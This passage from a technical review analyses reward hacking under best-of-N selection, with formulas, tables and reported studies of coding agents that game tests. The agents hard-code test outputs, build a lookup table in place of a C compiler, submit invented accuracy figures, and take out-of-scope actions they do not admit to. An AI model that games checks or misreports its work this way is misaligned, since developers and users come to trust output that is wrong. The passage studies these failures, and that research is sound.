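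*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) controls the reward model's accuracy exactly. The experiment gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. An artificial reward model rewarded the correct letter on a chosen share of questions and a wrong letter on the rest.

The model alone was right 63.4% of the time. Following only a proxy that was right on 20% of questions gave 20% accuracy. Best-of-N reaches the proxy's accuracy once N is large enough for every answer letter to appear among the samples. The base model can give any of the letters, so staying within what it can produce doesn't prevent reward hacking here.

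Wang and colleagues then used 200 questions with known answers to decide how much weight to give the proxy. When the proxy's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing, the best non-negative weight was zero, and accuracy stayed near that of the model alone. Those 200 questions were enough to prevent the damage, at least for an error this uniform.

### Where in the base model's output the errors lie

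Gao and colleagues expected most of the decline in their gold scores to come from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* tests that idea by lowering the scores of atypical answers. The method trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the base model. The small network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so the size of its error serves as a measure of how atypical an answer is. Selection then uses

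$$\text{adjusted score} = \hat r(y) - \lambda \,\|P(y) - T(y)\|^2$$

where T(y) is the reward model's features, P(y) is the small network's prediction of them and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model was OASST, and N went up to 512. The small network saw only answers to GSM8K training questions. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

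| Questions | Reward model alone | Typicality alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard, mixed reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline, which suggests that many of the damaging answers were atypical, even though the base model produced all of them within 512 draws. This result supports the idea that reward models score typical answers more reliably, but it contradicts the assumption that everything the base model writes is typical.

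Choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the scores from the reward model, OASST, worked nearly as well on GSM8K as using both, and better on the two harder sets. Typicality worked less well when it wasn't measured in the reward model's own features. When the small network learned to match a randomly initialised network instead, typicality alone gave 72.9% on GSM8K at N = 512, compared with 79.8% in the corresponding run with the reward model's features.

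Part of the gain seems to come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. According to the paper, most answers to easier problems contained the right number, but some didn't follow the format. OASST gave high scores to long explanations that didn't follow it, and the typicality penalty lowered their ranking. BigBench-Hard is largely multiple choice, and 1.7% is far below what guessing would achieve, so many of those answers probably failed on format too. Other answers were actually wrong. For example, a detailed solution to a laundry problem got the arithmetic wrong but still ranked near the top of 1,000 answers by reward. The combined score moved it to 996th place.

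Regularised best-of-N has a similar aim but doesn't train a second network. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) analysed several versions in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* and tested them on two datasets of instructions and conversations, AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's hh-rlhf. One version adds β log π(y) to each answer's reward, where π(y) is the answer's probability under the base model. With β = 0.1, an answer with probability e⁻⁸⁰ needs a reward more than three points higher than one with probability e⁻⁵⁰ to be chosen. Long answers usually have lower probabilities than short ones, so this version also tends to favour shorter answers.

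Another version converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then subtracts a penalty from its score based on its average distance from the rest of the batch, which favors answers that resemble the others. The number of comparisons grows with N², so this version takes a lot of compute for large batches.

Ichihara and colleagues also proposed versions that pick an answer at random from a reweighted distribution. The KL version uses the same exponential reweighting that is the target of KL-regularised reinforcement learning. They show that it gives the best worst-case reward over a set of possible errors in which the reward model overrates an answer of probability p by at most β log(1/p). With β = 0.1, that limit is 1.4 points for a one-in-a-million answer. The guarantee covers moderate overrating of rare answers but not the faulty sentence with a score of 100,000.

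In their experiments, the new method outperformed many existing ones in various settings. A much simpler rule, which penalises answers based only on their length, matched or beat the earlier regularised methods. If length alone accounts for that much, some of the errors that selection exploits involve a basic property of ordinary answers, as they did for Stiennon and colleagues' summaries.

### What a synthetic true score cannot reveal

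In Gao and colleagues' riddle example, the gold model scored the best-of-30,000 answer, a pothole, at 0.55 and the best-of-10 answer, a sponge, at 0.48. A person would probably judge the pothole worse, since the usual answer is a sponge. It still counts as an improvement in the experiment because the gold model's score is used as the measure of true quality.

Such mistakes are especially hard to notice when the proxy shares them. Gao and colleagues built both kinds of reward model on GPT-3, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models may keep their results from transferring to real settings. If both models overrate confident fabrications, selecting for them raises both scores and no over-optimisation shows up. Their setup also leaves out the difference between what human labellers choose and what people want, including cases where an answer only appears to do what the labeller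 asked.

The synthetic setting is also easier because its labels have no noise. Human labellers disagree roughly a quarter of the time. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Dubois and colleagues added this much noise to the labels, and best-of-N then got worse once N exceeded 16.

Checking the final number in a mathematics problem avoids the gold model's mistakes, but it also counts a solution as correct when faulty reasoning leads to the right number. Huang and colleagues expect best-of-N to do worse relative to their method when the true score also measures whether the proof is correct.

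Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and they warned that the fitted curves may not hold for more capable models that can.

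## Experiments in which software tests choose the answer

For programming tasks, a developer can choose among answers by running them. A verifier, such as a set of software tests, scores each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. A reward hack is a wrong program that passes. Best-of-N picks at random among the passing programs, because they all share the top score. We assume that the system returns nothing if no program passes.

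### The hacked share of accepted answers

On a single problem, let c be the chance that one sample is correct and passes, and h the chance that it is wrong and passes. A sample passes with probability h + c, so a passing sample is a hack with probability h/(h + c). Picking at random among the passing samples uses no information about which are correct, so the returned program has the same chance of being a hack. Therefore

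$$P(\text{hack}) = \frac{h}{h+c}\left[1-(1-h-c)^N\right], \qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{c}{h+c}\left[1-(1-h-c)^N\right]$$

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N samples passes. N appears only there, so drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return an answer but doesn't change the share of returned answers that are hacks. A system that stops at the first passing program has the same probabilities and uses less computation. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves the formula for correct answers and extends it to samples from several models.

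The table compares two invented problems. On both, the base model writes a hack once in 1,000 samples. It solves the easy problem in 20% of samples and the hard one once in 100,000.

| Problem | N | Hack returned | Correct program returned | Nothing passes | Hacked share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.1% | 20% | 80% | 0.5% |
| Easy | 16 | 0.5% | 97% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Easy | 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.5% | almost 0% | 0.5% |
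| Hard | 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% |
| Hard | 16 | 1.6% | 0.02% | 98% | 99% |
| Hard | 1,000 | 63% | 0.6% | 36% | 99% |

The hack is equally rare on both problems, but on the hard one almost every answer that passes the tests is a hack. A low hack rate therefore protects the user only if the model produces correct answers more often than hacks.

The bound Np limits the absolute risk, the chance that an attempt at the problem returns a hack. On the hard problem at N = 16, that risk is only 1.6%, so a developer who counts hacks per attempt might be satisfied. But a user sees only the programs that pass, and 99% of those are hacks. Over a million problems like the hard one, single draws would return about 1,000 hacks and 10 correct programs, while best-of-1,000 would return about 630,000 hacks and 6,300 correct programs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) recommends measuring hacking as a share of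 passing solutions, because otherwise a model that fails every visible test would appear not to hack at all.

On the easy problem, the bound is far too pessimistic. At N = 1,000 it reaches 100%, but the risk of a hack never exceeds 0.5% because correct programs are so common in the batch. If the tests also rejected half of the correct programs, c would fall to 10% and the hacked share would double to about 1%.

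The formula also gives the best N when wrong programs do damage. If a correct program is worth 1 and a hack is worth −λ, the expected value is (c − λh)/(h + c) multiplied by the chance that at least one program passes. Each extra draw raises this value if c is greater than λh and lowers it if c is smaller, in which case the developer does better not to attempt the problem. An intermediate N is best only when a developer uses the same N for problems of different difficulty.

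### Repeated sampling on short programming problems

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often programs that pass the tests are wrong. They used two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with each set's original tests as the verifier. The true score came from hidden tests in the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain many more tests. For each model, they had at least 200 samples per HumanEval+ problem and 50 per MBPP+ problem.

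One problem asked for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen, an older coding model, wrote a program that found them but also cut off their decimals. The program passed the original tests, whose lists contained only whole numbers, and failed the extended ones. This counts as a reward hack even though the model probably just made a mistake. *Countdown-Code* counts only programs that copy values from the visible tests or return hard-coded answers.

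Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. This limits how much repeated sampling can improve a weak model, because even with unlimited samples, its accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. For many of the weaker models, that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single sample. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

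Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval+ data and found what looks like the opposite trend. The share of wrong programs that pass rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. But Iyengar divides by all wrong programs, while Stroebl and colleagues divide by all passing programs. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 85% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 5% of its passing programs are wrong. The stronger model's errors pass the tests more often, but it makes far fewer of them. On a problem that neither model can solve, the stronger model loses that advantage, and if the same pass rates held, it would produce hacks about twenty times as often.

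To find the best number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Attempts that produced no passing program counted as zero. They tried every limit up to 200 attempts and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models whose curves they compared. They report that the best number is often below 10, even when computation carries no penalty. The best number was much higher for some models, especially Code Llama and Command models when the penalty for false positives was low, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

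### Why the share of wrong programs rises with N

The hacked share on each problem is fixed, but Stroebl and colleagues found that across a set of problems it rose with the number of attempts. Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B explains how. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with a correct program in 87% of samples, and the rest as hard, with a correct program in 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The hacked share is therefore 3.6% on easy problems and 63% on hard ones, whatever N is. For the whole set, these values give:

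| N | Correct program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing passes | Wrong share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 27% |
| No limit | 72% | 28% | 0% | 28% |

The first attempt produces a program that passes the tests on nine in ten easy problems. Later attempts are therefore mostly on hard problems, where most programs that pass are wrong. The first program to pass is wrong 16% of the time if it comes on the first attempt and 62% of the time if it comes on the fifth.

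If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best N in this model is 2. If it does twice as much harm, the best N is 1, and if it does more than about five times as much, generating no programs is best. A developer who can't tell easy problems from hard ones can therefore reduce the harm by stopping after a few attempts.

The real experiment may understate the problem. Stroebl and colleagues removed 28 MBPP+ problems on which every program that passed the original tests, whichever model wrote it, failed the extended ones. They removed these problems because the extended tests had bugs, mainly in handling large numbers. But the same rule would also remove a problem with correct extended tests if every passing program was a hack, as on the invented hard problem.

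These experiments also use models far behind current systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Command, Code Llama, CodeGen and Vicuna), and each problem asks for only a short function. The formula applies to any model, but the values of h and c vary between models.

### Coding agents on larger projects

More recent studies examine coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from real software projects, and each patch is graded by tests that developers originally wrote to check one particular fix. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that had passed these tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. They used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests didn't exercise. GPT-5 also wrote plausible but wrong patches, then tests to catch them.

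The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one case, 25 patches passed a password to another program without first converting it to text, and the original tests had used only passwords that were already text. Yu and colleagues classified 100 of the rejected patches by hand and found that 47 contained logic errors and 35 only partly fixed the problem.

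The new tests were also flawed for 53 of the 500 problems. They required details specific to the reference solution, so they could reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues repaired those tests before calculating the 20% figure. Excluding those 53 problems still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15%.

This study used the official tests to grade each agent's final patch, not to choose among several patches. If a developer used the same tests for best-of-N, the share of wrong patches would probably be similar at N = 1 and rise with N, because the remaining problems would be harder.

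SWE-bench Verified is going out of use. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen its problems in training, and recommends SWE-bench Pro. Yu and colleagues also found weak tests in SWE-bench Pro. On 150 of its problems, stronger tests lowered the agents' scores by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified, even though the Pro problems are much harder to solve.

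Outside benchmarks, agents often have to rely on tests they write or choose themselves. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing self-test in 893 runs of an agent based on Qwen3.6-27B. In about half the runs, the agent chose the test file or module that holds the hidden tests, and 28% of those patches still failed the hidden tests. When the agent ran only its own script, 40% of the patches failed them.

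In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to the same program in stages. When an agent had passed the hidden tests at the previous stage, 29% of its passing self-tests were false passes, compared with 76% when it had failed them. Harder projects probably account for some of this difference, but agents also rarely noticed their earlier errors and kept building on faulty code.

### Search that prefers the hack

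Many systems score a program by the fraction of tests it passes, so selection can pick a hack over a legitimate but incomplete solution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked combinations of those features.

One task was to build a compiler for the C language. During a search, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that matched the visible test programs to stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it for its higher visible score. A strict pass-or-fail rule would have rejected both programs.

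The bound on best-of-N doesn't apply directly to this search because the agent revised its programs after seeing test results instead of drawing independent samples. The final program can therefore be one the agent would almost never have written in a single attempt, as with choosing the best continuation at every step.

Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare in *SpecBench*. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together, such as database commands that couldn't share information within one query. More search did not reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was larger for weaker models and tended to be larger for longer programs.

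### Stronger tests

Adding a test to a pass-or-fail verifier can't increase h, because a program must still pass all the old tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) added machine-generated tests to 300 programming problems. The share of wrong programs that passed fell from an average of 8.3% to 2.1%, and didn't rise on any problem.

The same reduction in h would lower the hacked share on the invented easy problem from 0.5% to 0.13%. On the hard problem, best-of-1,000 would return a hack 22% of the time instead of 63%, but 96% of the accepted programs would still be hacks. To cut that share to 1%, the tests would have to make hacks about 10,000 times rarer without rejecting correct programs.

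Such problems exist in practice. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tried to strengthen the tests in a set of coding tasks and often found that every passing patch except the reference solution was wrong.

Stricter checking lowers the share of accepted answers that are hacks only if it removes a larger fraction of the hacks than of the correct answers. Tests written by a model can fail to do this. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that on a small subset of problems, up to 10% of the generated tests accepted wrong patches and rejected correct ones.

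Asking several language models to judge an answer can also fail the condition, because they often make the same mistakes. Iyengar compared a single judgement with a majority of nine on the MATH-500 problems. Using the majority raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%. The increase was proportionally larger for wrong answers, so the extra judgements didn't help. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using the majority led to more wrong answers being rejected and improved the final accuracy by 4.8 percentage points at N = 64.

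Showing an agent more tests also had mixed results in *SpecBench*. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests of combined features, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that richer tests help when the agent can solve the task but lacks the right feedback.

### Proof checkers

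Stroebl and colleagues exempt verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. Their example is a proof checker, which checks every logical step of a formal proof. If the checker is sound, h is zero and every accepted proof is correct, so drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a proof without adding hacks. For a theorem that the base model proves once in 100,000 attempts, best-of-1,000 finds a proof 1% of the time and best-of-300,000 finds one 95% of the time.

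This fully solves the problem of wrong programs that pass, provided that the formal statement matches what the developer wants. In mathematics, the statement may be short enough for a person to read carefully. For software, the developer has to write a specification, and a wrong program can satisfy a faulty one. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes an earlier investigation of six systems verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The investigation found ten errors in their specifications, each of which allowed a wrong program to pass verification. In such cases, h is above zero, and the formula for the hacked share applies again.

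The system must also prevent the model from changing the statement it is asked to prove. *AxDafny* (2026) has a language model write verified programs. It treats the specification as fixed and checks whether the model has altered it or used a vacuous proof, which satisfies the checker without establishing anything useful.

Even the checker can contain a bug. The July 2026 release note for Lean (2026), a widely used proof checker, describes a flaw that let a malicious program make Lean accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, the error was in the implementation, not the underlying theory, and the developers published a fix within an hour of the report. Proofs written in the usual way couldn't exploit the flaw, because another part of Lean catches the faulty definition first. Running a second, independent checker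 makes such an exploit harder. According to the release note, however, one proof could exploit separate bugs in both checkers, as Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw, had demonstrated.

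## Counts of reward hacks in models' ordinary outputs

Best-of-N returns a hack with probability at most Np, where p is the chance that a single sampled answer is a hack, so how well best-of-N limits hacking depends on p. The examples so far mostly used made-up values of p, but since 2025 several groups have measured it, nearly always on programming tasks, where hacks are easier to recognise than in essays. In most of their experiments the model works as an agent, so one draw is a complete run, including any failed attempts along the way.

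### Problems with an honest solution

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition programming problems, and made cheating easy by letting the agents read and edit both the test cases and the script that ran them. To find hacks, the researchers held back some tests from each problem, looked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished programs. They then reviewed every flagged run by hand.

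On 145 unambiguous problems, OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5) hacked once (0.7%), Anthropic's Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) three times (2.1%) and Google's Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) once (0.7%). On the other nine problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, the rates were 44%, 33% and 22%, though each is based on only two to four hacks.

These counts cover obvious cheating, while best-of-N selects any program that passes the visible tests. Two of Claude Code's three hacks on unambiguous problems failed those tests, so best-of-N would have rejected them. Eight of its other programs passed the visible tests but were wrong, because they were too slow or relied on a rule of thumb that doesn't always work. If every wrong program that passes counts as a hack, p is 6.2%, and 13% of the programs that pass are hacks.

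In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) read 700 programs by a model they had trained with reinforcement learning and found a hacking pattern in 60 of them (8.6%). Most of the 60 had sample inputs and outputs written into the code. All but one of the 60 failed every hidden test, and the exception also contained a correct algorithm. Selecting programs with the hidden tests would therefore not reward the hacks, but selecting with the samples might return many of them.

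*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer jobs, such as searching server logs or building a small prediction model. It flagged exploits by applying fixed rules to each run's log of commands and file changes. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, which never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

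Reward hacking rates in Thaman's tests ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts but required more work to solve honestly. All 13 rates rose on these versions. The two Claude models' rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, but neither increase is statistically significant by itself.

Gabor and colleagues found no significant change in hacking over time across all developers, but they did find a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, from a high rate for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to none for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They warn that their test problems stayed the same while models improved, so models may now hack on harder tasks instead.

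### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) makes reward hacks easy to detect by altering existing tests so that they contradict the task. For example, a test might require a function to report that 7 is not prime. Any program that passes must be a hack, so hacks can be counted by counting passes.

The instructions told the models to stop and report faulty tests. GPT-5 still passed in 76% of runs when one expected value in a software project's tests was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On single-function problems from LiveCodeBench with one wrong value, it passed in 2.9% of runs. Gabor and colleagues point out that some of these passes came from correcting a faulty test, which a user might want.

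The rates also depend heavily on how the task is set up. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, rewording the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the software projects, letting the model hand the task back to a person cut it from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for the models tried, but those models also solved fewer of the original problems. A model therefore has no single value of p, and a rate measured with one prompt may be useless for another.

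Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b on the same kind of task before training it on hackable problems. It hacked 3% of the altered LiveCodeBench problems. They also prepared versions of the model that followed a written set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. One of these versions hacked 0.5% of the same problems.

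That same version hacked 23% of the time on ordinary writing tasks. The prompts described an exploitable grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by the number of grateful phrases, and another language model judged whether the answer exploited it. This setup is closer to scoring by a crude reward model than any of the programming tests are, and the rate of hacking is far higher than in those tests.

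### Evaluators' reports on frontier agents

Organisations that test new models have also begun to report cheating. METR, an independent evaluator, found 18 hacks in 789 runs of GPT-5 (2.3%), according to Gabor and colleagues. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked attempted out-of-scope actions during tests of computer-hacking skills. The models did not reliably admit this when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI checked five models and that GPT-5.4 attempted such actions in 14.1% of runs.

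METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an automated summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, METR found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks that take eight hours or more. This is a share of accepted answers, as in the pass-or-fail formulas for software tests, so it can't be compared directly with rates per run. For instance, if only a tenth of runs succeeded, 16% of successful runs would correspond to a p of 1.6%.

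Models can cheat often enough to make their abilities hard to measure. METR estimates a time horizon for each model, based on how long the tasks it can complete would take a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of cheating METR had recorded in a public model. Its estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

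### Hacks the base model has already learned

Almost all of these models had been through reinforcement learning before anyone counted their hacks. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as part of the default training recipe for major model families since DeepSeek-R1. For models not trained with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers, the paper had to use two older ones, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) says that developers keep their training recipes secret, which makes it impossible to tell how much of a frontier model's hacking comes from reinforcement learning.

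Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes closest to an answer. Both started from the same pretrained model, but DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on demonstrations and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 hacked in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%, with a similar gap on all four kinds of task. The two training pipelines also differ in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

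R1-Zero produces hacks at 23 times the rate of V3. Best-of-23 sampling from V3 could raise its rate by that factor at most, and only if hacks always scored higher than honest answers. A developer who replaces V3 with R1-Zero gets the same increase from a single sample, and applying best-of-N to R1-Zero can then multiply the higher rate.

### From a rate to a number of draws

Suppose that a hack wins whenever one is in the batch. It becomes more likely than not when (1 − p)ᴺ falls below one half, which for small p happens at

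$$N \approx \frac{\ln 2}{p} \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

That is 69 draws for p = 1% and about 6,900 for p = 1 in 10,000. The table applies the rule to some of the measured rates, using the exact formula where p is large.

| Model and tasks | Hacks per run | Draws until a hack is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, software projects with contradictory tests (Zhong and colleagues) | 54% | 1 |
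| GPT-5.4, tests of hacking skills (The Decoder) | 14.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, office and programming jobs (Thaman) | 13.9% | 5 |
| GPT-5, METR's tasks (Gabor and colleagues) | 2.3% | 30 |
| GPT-5, unambiguous competition problems (Gabor and colleagues) | 0.7% | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3, office and programming jobs (Thaman) | 0.6% | 115 |

Most of these numbers are within the range that developers use, so the cap on the density ratio does not prevent hacks of this kind, and only the scorer can still exclude them.

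Lowering p reduces the bound Np as much as lowering N by the same factor. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit by removing access to the grader's files, protecting the checking scripts and verifying each step. The average hack rate across models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed. The bound is therefore about the same for best-of-64 on the protected tasks as for best-of-8 on the original ones.

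### Why an average rate can mislead

The rates in the table are averages over many tasks, but the formula uses p for a single prompt. GPT-5 hacked on five of the 154 *EvilGenie* problems, or 3.2%. At that rate on every problem, best-of-16 could return a hack on 41% of them. With separate rates for ambiguous and unambiguous problems, the figure falls to 16%, but on each of the nine ambiguous problems the batch would almost certainly contain a hack.

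The same uncertainty remains within each group. GPT-5 hacked once on the 145 unambiguous problems. It might have a 0.7% chance of hacking on each of them, in which case best-of-16 could select a hack on up to 10% of them. Or it might always hack on one problem and never on the others, in which case drawing more samples wouldn't lead to hacks on any other problems. One run per problem can't distinguish these cases. Repeated runs could, but they would take much more compute.

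### Bounding a hack that nobody has seen

A developer who has looked for a hack and found none can still put an upper limit on p. If a prompt produces a hack with probability p, the chance that k independent samples are all clean is (1 − p)ᵏ. Values of p for which this chance is below 5% are hard to reconcile with a clean record, so with 95% confidence

$$p < \frac{-\ln 0.05}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

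To keep the chance of any hack among 1,000 samples under 1%, the chance p that a single sample is a hack must be below about 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 samples on that prompt with no hacks among them. In general, checking a prompt takes about 300N samples, 300 times as many as best-of-N uses to answer it. For best-of-64, that is 19,200. If one of k samples is a hack, the upper limit on p rises to about 4.7/k, and the developer needs about 474,000 samples in all to show the same thing at N = 1,000.

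Published tests are far smaller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced no hacks in roughly 275 observations on Thaman's standard tasks, and Thaman gives 1.3% as the upper end of the 95% interval for its hack rate. That is slightly higher than the 3/k rule gives, because Thaman's interval is two-sided. At a rate of 1.3%, at least one hack would be more likely than not in 53 draws.

Spreading the 300,000 samples over 300,000 different prompts gives a weaker assurance. If all the samples are clean, the average p across such prompts is below 1 in 100,000, and the average risk at N = 1,000 is below 1%. But one prompt in a hundred could still have a p of 1 in 1,000, and on those prompts best-of-1,000 would return a hack up to 63% of the time.

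### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to estimate with less testing how models will respond to the worst prompts. A prompt's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behaviour. This probability can be very small but nonzero even if the behaviour never appears in testing. The largest elicitation probabilities in a set of prompts tend to grow in a regular way as the set gets bigger.

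The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small probabilities.
3. Take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts scoring above ψ.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n to forecast the worst prompt among n, then convert the score back into a probability.

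The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches the Gumbel distribution, and the logarithm of its tail is nearly a straight line.

In terms of p, the line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks −log p by a constant factor. Suppose that the most hack-prone prompt in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the most hack-prone in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. The exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds. The last two rows of the table extend the pattern:

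| Prompts | Highest p | Risk on that prompt at N = 64, if a hack always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 66% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see no hacks. But among 100,000 prompts, the prompt most likely to elicit a hack would probably produce one under best-of-64.

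Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, mainly with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of sizes and models, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

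Jones and colleagues did not test reward hacks, and applying their method to hacks raises some difficulties. Measuring a one-in-a-million probability by sampling takes millions of samples, so for most of their experiments they instead computed the probability of one exact sentence from the model's token probabilities. A hack can take many forms, and the probability of one exact program would leave out the others. They also ran a smaller test with 100 or more samples per request. In that test, they predicted when the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and 75% of their predictions were correct.

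The forecasts also assume that future prompts resemble the tested ones. A prompt may have a high p because of a defect that none of the tested prompts has, such as a faulty test case. If the tested problems all have sound test cases, their ten highest scores would do little to predict a jump like the one from 0.7% to 44% in *EvilGenie*.

### Hacks missing from the counts

A count of reward hacks includes only those its detector recognises. Zhong and colleagues could measure how many a detector misses because they designed their tasks so that every pass is a hack. Language models that read the records caught 86–89% of the hacks on LiveCodeBench problems but only 42–65% of those on the larger software projects. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge for GPT-5 missed about one hack in six. Held-back tests also have gaps, since three of Claude Code's faulty programs passed every visible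 and hidden test.

If a detector catches a fraction s of hacks, k clean samples show only that the hack rate p is below 3/(sk). With s = 42%, the number of clean samples required rises from 300,000 to about 714,000. Removing the flagged answers before selection leaves 58% of the hacks in the pool, so a hack becomes more likely than not after only about 1.7 times as many draws as before.

Detectors can also miss more hacks from one model than from another. After Khursheed and colleagues trained their models on hackable problems, a small Claude model that saw only the actions caught 86% of gpt-oss-20b's hacks on the altered LiveCodeBench problems and 61% of the hacks by the versions with written rules. With that detector, two models that hack equally often would appear to hack at different rates.

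If no detector recognises a kind of hack, s is zero, and no number of clean samples gives a limit on p. Better tests can reduce this problem in programming benchmarks, but most questions to a chatbot have no tests. A count would include the false answer about why the sky is blue only if the person or model checking it could recognise the error.

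## Studies of models trained on the selected outputs

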